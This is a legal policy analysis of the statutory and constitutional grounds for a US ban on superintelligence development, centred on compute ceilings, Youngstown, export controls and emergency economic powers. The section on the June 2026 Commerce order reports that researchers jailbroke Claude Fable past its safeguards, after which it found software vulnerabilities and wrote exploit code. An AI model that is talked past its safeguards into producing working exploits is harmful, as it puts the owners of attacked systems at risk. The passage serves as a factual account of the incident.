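# Legal authority for a national ban on superintelligence development in the United States

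## What a national halt would forbid, and who could order it

Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people across nearly all kinds of thinking. No federal statute in force defines the word or forbids building such AI. A national halt would be a legal order that stops its development inside the United States. Congress wrote none of its existing laws with such an order in mind, so lawyers have to ask whether any of them could authorize one and, if not, whether the president could act without statutory authority.

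### What has to stop

A training run is a computation that uses a very large body of data to produce an AI model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A law could therefore restrict training a model, running it, selling access to it, or publishing its weights.

A ban on training would stop new models but allow companies to keep running existing ones. A ban on running models would cover those too, which matters if they are good enough to do much of the research on their successors. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls that process recursive self-improvement and treats it as something developers must avoid without human oversight. A ban on selling models would cut off revenue, though a company could still use its model in-house. A ban on publishing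 weights would have to take effect before they are released, because a court order cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded.

A concrete example makes legal powers easier to compare. The example halt used here is a federal rule, with criminal penalties, that forbids anyone in the United States to start or continue training an AI model above a fixed compute ceiling, which is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The rule idles the chips that would do this training, but it does not restrict running, selling or publishing models. Training at this scale is the easiest of these activities for a government to find because it needs enormous data centers and few companies can afford it.

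The ceiling has to restrict work now under way, and public figures for late 2026 are patchy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that estimates the computing used to train AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but that entry looks out of date. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic seems to use less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the company as saying that most of its models used no more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

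The example halt sets its ceiling at 10^26 operations. That would have stopped Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra and perhaps Anthropic's largest models, but most of the year's Claude models would have fallen below it. A ceiling of 10^27 would have stopped no training run on public record. President Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's 2025 law on frontier developers also use the 10^26 figure. The count includes every stage of training, plus the training of any earlier model the new one builds on, to keep developers from avoiding the ceiling by splitting one run into several.

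An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic–Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, it would reach the ceiling in about four days. An inspector would have to monitor what the chips are doing, because counting them would reveal little.

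A fixed computing ceiling becomes harder to maintain over time for two reasons. First, better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing. Nesov guesses that the methods new in 2026 are equivalent to about three times as much computing, so a model under the ceiling next year may be more capable than one over it today. Second, the number of developers who can reach the ceiling grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as the cautious and aggressive cases, and more than 200 by 2030. This growth would increase a licensing agency's workload or, under a flat ban, give more companies a reason to sue.

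OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pacing AI partly by another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan notes in reply that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Computing has a clearer advantage for a criminal law, because a developer can calculate the total before a training run begins and so know whether the run would be a crime.

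### Statute, rule and executive order

Congress could enact the example halt itself. Congress has no general constitutional power to legislate for health and safety, but it may regulate interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court reads that power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Training a commercial model on thousands of chips falls far more clearly within the commerce power. The statute would last until Congress repealed it or, if it had a sunset clause, until the expiry date set in that clause.

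Agencies such as the Commerce Department make rules, and a valid rule binds the public as a statute does. But an agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. Congress can make it a crime to break an agency's rules, but an agency cannot do so on its own. A later administration can withdraw a rule, though it usually has to repeat the rulemaking procedure and give reasons.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only to the extent that a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over them, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office.

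The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 demands little of AI companies. It creates a voluntary framework for frontier models, the most capable of their time, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client alert *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. The government gains no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official has since told reporters the framework is final.

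The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly set up classified tests of a model's hacking ability. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which Trump cut to 30 after objecting that it would stifle innovation. If the 30 days run out and the testers still have objections, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. None of this restricts training. The Brennan Center adds that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Congress has not done so, though *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, announced a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence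 Act in September 2026.

### The steel mills, and a president acting alone

The leading case on whether a president can act without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8 of that year, hours before a strike that he feared would cut off weapons for the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He cited no statute that allowed it. He reported the seizure to Congress the next day and offered to abide by its decision, but Congress did nothing. The companies sued Sawyer, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three.

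Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave the president the power at issue. Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had authorized them, opposed them, or been silent.

- **Congress has authorized the act.** The president holds his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a court will usually strike the act down only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
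- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only his own constitutional powers to rely on, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share the authority. He expected the result there to depend on events more than on theory.
- **Congress has opposed the act, openly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

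Justice Jackson concluded that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills was at its "lowest ebb." Congress had passed several laws on labor disputes and on taking private property, and Truman had followed none of them. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize property in such strikes.

A halt ordered without a statute would raise the same dispute as Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government would argue that Congress has not addressed superintelligence, that the danger is a matter of national defense, and that the commander in chief may act on it. Challengers would answer that Congress has addressed the subject, citing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which lists continued American leadership in AI research among its purposes. Congress has also given presidents specific powers over trade, foreign transactions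 and defense production, each with its own limits, and a president who bypassed all of them would be in much the same position as Truman. If Congress voted down a ban, challengers could also cite that vote, much like Congress's 1947 refusal to authorize seizures in labor disputes. A bill that died in committee would be much weaker evidence, since most bills fail.

The challengers have the better argument, at least against a standing rule. An emergency might change that for a while. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, accepted that a president has wide authority in a grave emergency, but objected because Congress had laid down procedures for this kind of crisis. A court might tolerate an order to switch off a particular data center during an attack, but a permanent ceiling on everyone's training runs is much closer to legislation.

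The example halt's criminal penalties would require a statute, even if the rest of the halt could survive without one. The Supreme Court has held since *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that only Congress can create federal crimes. A president acting alone could issue the ceiling and threaten to withhold contracts, but could not send anyone to prison for ignoring the ceiling.

### How a challenge reaches court

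To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. A developer planning a training run above the ceiling would easily have standing, and would not have to break the law first, because a credible threat of prosecution is enough. A cloud company that rents out the chips could probably sue as well. Someone who fears superintelligence and sues to make the government impose a halt would have a much harder time than a company challenging one. Courts do not hear grievances that a plaintiff shares with the whole public, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

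Companies would usually challenge a halt issued by an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or skips required procedure. For most binding rules, the agency must publish a draft and take public comments, which takes months. It may skip these steps for good cause or where a military or foreign affairs function is involved, and the government would surely claim both exceptions. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, so companies that object to an executive order sue the officials who carry it out, as the steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer in 1952.

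A lawsuit can take years, and a halted developer would want relief within days, so it would ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the rule while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. *Winter* was about Navy sonar exercises that threatened whales. The Court sided with the Navy, largely because it gave great weight to senior officers' judgment about what training the Navy needed.

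That precedent would help the government defend a halt. Lost money does not usually count as irreparable harm, though some courts make an exception when the government's legal immunity prevents the plaintiff from ever recovering it. A developer would have a stronger argument that it is losing months in a race with its rivals, but the government would answer that the halt stops its rivals too. Officials would also state under oath that the forbidden runs endanger the country. A judge could think the halt is probably unlawful and still leave it in force until the case ends.

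In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy for everyone and not only for the plaintiffs. Several judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Court did not decide whether the order was lawful. Under the ruling, an injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

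The Supreme Court has limited injunctions to protecting the parties who sue, which is a large obstacle to challengers of most federal policies because millions of affected people never sue. The limit would matter less here, because the developers that can reach 10^26 operations are few and rich, and each could bring its own case. It could also let one company with an injunction train while its competitors sit idle, and a halt that doesn't bind one leading developer has lost most of its purpose. The Court left open class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. It also left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act allows a judge to vacate an agency rule, which would lift the rule for everyone at once. A halt issued as an agency rule may therefore be easier to block in a single case than one issued as an executive order.

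### The statutes already on the books

A president acting alone stands on weak legal ground, so the practical question is which existing statute could authorize a halt. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum, is an early systematic survey. It covers what it calls AI oversight, which means tracking and licensing the hardware for frontier systems, tracking and licensing their creation, and licensing their release. This is relevant to a halt because an agency that refused every license would in effect impose one.

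The memorandum ranks the powers by how relevant they are likely to be. The upper part of the list runs as follows.

| Power, in the Institute's order | What it could do | Likelihood of use, as the Institute saw it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports on training runs; in theory, steer chips to approved companies or order the others to put different work first | Reasonably likely, in some further role |
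| Export Administration Regulations | Require a license to send chips, software or unpublished weights abroad, or to share them with foreigners in the US | New uses likely soon |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block or set terms for deals with a foreign party in a declared emergency | Already in use, for checks on foreign cloud customers |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize devices that emit radio-frequency radiation, arguably including computers, in a proclaimed emergency | Unlikely |
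| Conditions on federal money | Bind contractors and grant recipients to safety terms | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Pursue unfair or deceptive practices, case by case | Unlikely for licensing |
| Review of foreign investment | Block or unwind foreign stakes in US companies | Unlikely as a direct control |

The Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons come below these. The Institute deliberately included a wide range of powers, even some it thought nobody would use.

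The Institute concludes that existing law cannot deliver full oversight and that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Each existing power falls short of the example halt. Export controls apply only to transfers, and a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps the weights in the country may transfer nothing. The emergency economic powers require a foreign party. Conditions on federal money don't reach companies that take none, unless the government also forbids contractors to deal with those companies, a step the Institute calls novel but likely to hold up in court. The Defense Production Act comes closest, since it reaches domestic industry directly. But the government has not used the Act's power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators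 rather than to halt production.

The Institute ranked the powers by relevance and separately estimated how likely the government was to use each one. It declined to estimate how any of them would fare in court because too much depends on the details, so a high ranking does not guarantee that a halt would survive a legal challenge. Its forecast for export controls has held up: in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

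## Export controls: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable went on general sale with heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

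A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required the company, until further notice, to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reprints the wording. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

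A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, triggered the order. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this mattered. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the administration's version from David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon".

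In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". After two weeks of testing, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the government had restricted one company's sale of a capability that several others still offered. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to another office in the department.

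Pressure to lift the order built quickly. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated June 14, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal authority and his criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds software for lawyers, sued over the order after its developers living in Canada lost access to the model they worked with.

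Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he dropped the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). It had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests. Fable returned on July 1. The government had taken a leading model off the market for 18 days and won concessions for its return, and no court had ruled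 on whether it had the authority to do so.

### How a letter becomes a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, control exports of goods, software and technology, including those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The usual control is a requirement that the exporter get a license, which BIS can refuse.

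An export ordinarily sends an item out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. The regulations define an "in-country transfer" as a change of user or use within a single foreign country, not within the United States. When one Texas company gives a file to another and no foreigner is involved, none of the three has occurred.

ECRA's definition of an export also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the EAR treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The reasoning is that someone who has studied a controlled design can take the knowledge home without carrying any documents. If a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco opens a controlled file, that legally counts as an export to France. Green card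 holders, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons.

BIS normally imposes a license requirement by publishing a rule that adds an item to the Commerce Control List. It can instead send one company an is-informed letter stating that a particular item, customer or destination now needs a license, which binds the company once it has been notified. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes BIS regularly using these letters for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, often before issuing public rules. The letters stay private unless someone leaks them. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications.

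Such orders are probably also exempt from the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a fast procedure for striking down new agency rules. The act does not cover rules aimed at a named entity, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is an EAR provision on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* confirms that Lutnick named this risk in the letter. The concern is reasonable for a model good at hacking, but it does not explain why the order required licenses for users in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown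 knows of no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners worldwide.

The other ground is ECRA's section on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It fits better because it expressly mentions telling a person that a license is required as a type of interim control. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. If Commerce never put models like Fable through that process, Anthropic could have argued that the interim power was not yet available. Kessler's testimony that letters like Anthropic's need no interagency review would have helped that argument, though he was speaking of letters in general.

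### Weights, outputs or any use at all

A license requirement must apply to an item, and it is not obvious what the item was in the June 2026 order. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs, and on any foreign use of the running model.

A control on the weights is the easiest to defend, because the weights are a file containing the technology, and sending it abroad looks like any other export. Mayer Brown sees a gap even here, because the EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. A control on weights would also have done little about the jailbreak, since customers send prompts and receive answers without the weights leaving Anthropic's servers. It would instead have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

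A control on the models' outputs would reach customers. If Fable writes out a method for breaking into a power company's network, the text might itself be information for developing or using a controlled cyber tool, and the user has clearly received it. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick put the license requirement on the two models, not on any category of answer, and did not say which controlled items those answers would help anyone build. Most of what Fable produces is ordinary office work. To justify blocking all of it, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous part, which the two sides disputed.

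The control on any use shut the models down, and it has the weakest legal basis. BIS told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner run software on an American server, without handing over code or technology, is not an export. In a 2016 rule it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce's best reply is that use can transfer technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay has a good counterexample. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers execute, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the original source.

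In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is fair but not strong, because a vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what a 2018 statute means, and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has.

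BIS's own later conduct is more telling. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes. Exporters now need a license for such chips if they know that a data center will use them to sell large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The line is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. So the license attaches to the shipment of the hardware, which is an export on anyone's reading, and BIS did not need to claim that remote use is one. (BIS (2026) announced this as a rule on "super intelligence" chips. It meant the AI chips now on sale, and the phrase has no connection with any test of how capable a model is.)

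### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce had tried to control model weights once before, through a public rule. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The threshold for weights was 10^26 training operations, the same as in the example halt, and the rule did not cover models whose developers had already published the weights.

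On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. GAO found that in May 2026 the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still legally in effect, because Commerce had not carried out the procedure for removing it. Commentators have tended to write as if the rescission happened on the day of the announcement. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, a published control on model weights was therefore still in effect, but Commerce had said it would not enforce it and used a private letter instead. The November 2026 rule rescinded the earlier one.

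The Diffusion Rule was the broadest use of ECRA against AI models that any administration has attempted. It would still have allowed an American company to train a model of any size in the United States, because its license requirement for models applied only to transferring the weights.

### Would ECRA reach the example halt?

A company that trains above the ceiling in Texas, with American engineers and on chips it already owns, exports nothing, so ECRA's power over exports does not apply to it. Neither does the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to some goods made abroad with American technology.

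The government would have to use a different part of ECRA, which covers what GAO calls "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons" even when they do not involve an export. In October 2022 BIS used this power to stop Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China, even where nothing American crossed the border. The statute limits this power to activities relating to specific nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, some related plants and projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

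A government lawyer determined to defend a ban would rely on the authority over biological weapons. If tests showed that models above the ceiling can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the lawyer could argue that training one is an activity relating to biological weapons, which BIS can forbid. But the provision covers only "specific" weapons. A general-purpose model is not a particular weapon, and a reading loose enough to cover it would also cover a good deal of university microbiology. The argument also fits the compute ceiling badly, since a developer can remove the biology from a very large model and a small model can specialize in it. I would not expect a court to accept the argument for a general ban, though an order against one model with a proven ability to help make weapons would have a better chance.

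ECRA would be more effective at restricting access by developers' own foreign staff. BIS could send a letter to each of the few developers near the ceiling, requiring a license before any foreign person saw the weights, the unpublished training code or the technical know-how behind them. This is a much more conventional deemed export than a customer's chat with Fable, because the employees actually receive the technology. If BIS refused the licenses, a laboratory that relies on foreign researchers would immediately lose them from its most important projects. Rozenshtein expects that, over time, even a control on weights alone would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

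That would slow training, perhaps badly, but would not forbid it. Citizens and green card holders could keep working, and a company could rebuild its teams around them. The burden would also depend on the nationality of a laboratory's staff, so one with few foreign employees would gain on its rivals. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos within two weeks, which suggests that Commerce was reluctant to cause this result.

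Another order would also harm customers less. Foreign users could lose access for as long as it lasted, but Americans lost Fable in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Having seen this, a company can build a nationality check in advance and keep serving Americans during the next order.

Commerce could still bargain, offering to leave a company's exports alone if the company promised not to train above the ceiling. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler answered that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic made promises in June, though much milder ones. A halt on these terms would last only as long as each company preferred foreign revenue to a bigger model, and a laboratory that kept its best systems for internal use would have little reason to agree.

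### Getting an ECRA order before a judge

The Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review do not apply to what Commerce does under ECRA. BIS therefore need not consult the public before acting, and plaintiffs cannot challenge a control in court as arbitrary or badly reasoned. The main exception is civil fines, which BIS can impose only after a formal hearing.

Challengers can still claim that Commerce has exceeded its statutory authority, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass and confined them to cases where an agency plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition. FedEx brought one against the EAR in 2019, objecting to its liability for illegal contents in packages that it had no practical way to check. The government argued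 that the court had no jurisdiction, according to the opinion in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). The judge dismissed the case, and the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed in 2022, finding that Commerce had stayed within the statute. *Out of Control*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, calls domestic challenges to another part of the export rules "relative long shots".

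Legion took this route in June. It argues that the order exceeds ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argues that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order, which is normally a remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the exemption was probably its biggest obstacle. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with little to decide. Legion could respond that the government cannot end a case by stopping conduct it is free to resume.

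Constitutional claims are harder to keep out of court. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts will not read a statute to bar them unless Congress has been very clear, and ECRA does not mention them. The most useful precedent on procedure is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site, under a law that barred judicial review of his decision. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company still had a due process right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern and required the company to comply within an hour and a half. The government could argue that an emergency justified acting before a hearing, but it would owe the company one soon afterwards.

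Anthropic might also have claimed that the order was retaliation for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk, publicly celebrated the order. This argument would mostly fail against a halt that applied to every developer. Whether weights or model outputs count as speech is a separate First Amendment question.

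An ultra vires claim against the example halt would be unusually strong, because exporting a model is so plainly different from training one. A developer could still lose, because the claim requires a specific statutory prohibition and ECRA nowhere says that Commerce may not regulate domestic training. The surest way to raise the argument would be as a defense to a criminal charge, where the court must decide whether the statute authorized the rule the defendant broke, but few executives would risk prosecution to do so.

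### Penalties, and how long a control lasts

A president cannot create crimes alone, but ECRA would supply criminal penalties if it applied. Wilfully breaking any regulation, order or license issued under the Act is a federal crime punishable by fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, according to a Justice Department court filing. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also take away a company's right to export anything, which may be the penalty that a firm with customers and data centers around the world fears most.

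ECRA has no sunset clause and does not require a declared emergency. Congress designed it this way because the previous export statute kept lapsing, and presidents had to use emergency powers to keep the regulations in force for most of the years between 1994 and 2018. An is-informed letter has no expiry date either, and the June order ran "until further notice". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for worrying models under a temporary classification called 0Y521, which would apply to every developer. Those listings lapse after a year unless BIS extends them or gives the item a permanent category.

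In practice a control lasts as long as the administration wants it. Lutnick ended the June order with another letter. Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, 18 months before formally repealing it. A year after the announcement, GAO concluded that it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Anyone who wanted the Diffusion Rule enforced would have struggled to get a court order, since judges rarely review an agency's choice not to enforce.

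## Emergency economic powers: the 2026 Supreme Court ruling on tariffs

Presidents once kept the export regulations in force with emergency powers from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which is mainly a sanctions law. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024), a report for Congress, places it at the center of the modern American sanctions regime, and presidents have used it against Iran, North Korea and al Qaeda. It covers transactions inside the United States as well as exports, as long as a foreigner has an interest in the property involved. A president who wanted to stop a training run in Texas would therefore consider using it early. The Supreme Court examined the Act's limits in February 2026, when it ruled against President Trump's tariffs.

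### What IEEPA lets a president do

Before using IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may use the Act's powers only to deal with that threat, and the U.S. Code requires a new declaration for any new threat. He could not, for example, use the emergency over Iran to halt AI training.

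Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, the president may then, among other things, regulate, compel, nullify, prevent or prohibit the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, importation or exportation of property. In the tariff case, Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the section, which combine to make 99 separate powers. Each applies only to property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest.

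IEEPA's requirement that a transaction involve a foreign interest still leaves the president a lot of power at home. In June 2024 the Commerce Department relied on the act to bar Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States, even through its American subsidiary. Those sales all involved a Russian company's product, but a laboratory that trains a model on its own chips, with its own staff and American investors' money, may have no foreign party in the transaction.

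IEEPA also gives the president no power to regulate, directly or indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, or the import and export of "information or informational materials". The last exemption covers any format, including films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. Two federal judges relied largely on this exemption when they blocked Trump's 2020 IEEPA restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, because the app carries its users' videos across borders.

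A developer could argue that model weights are information in this sense. The argument would be fairly strong against an order that stopped it publishing weights to the world, though it is complicated by the exemption's exclusion of some items that the export laws control, which the exemption identifies by citing provisions that Congress repealed in 2018. The argument is weak against the example halt, which restricts a computation rather than imports or exports. A challenger could rely on the word "indirectly", since nobody can export a model that nobody has trained, but by the same reasoning the exemption would also protect the import of printing presses.

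A halt ordered under IEEPA would carry criminal penalties, which a president acting alone cannot create. A willful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the civil fine is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The president can also demand sworn reports about any transaction the Act covers. Companies that obey an order in good faith are immune from liability for doing so, so a cloud provider could cut off a customer's training run without paying damages for breach of contract.

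### The tariffs and the ruling

On February 1, 2025, Trump announced tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on goods from China, citing emergencies over illegal drugs. On April 2 he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

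Two small businesses, one of them the toy company Learning Resources, sued in the federal district court in Washington. Five more small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialist court in New York. Both groups won, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the second ruling. But the lower courts suspended their decisions during the appeals, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026. The worldwide tariffs stayed in effect for more than ten months after they were announced, even though the challengers won at every stage on an expedited schedule.

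In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on the president's power under the act to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. It conceded that he has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress.

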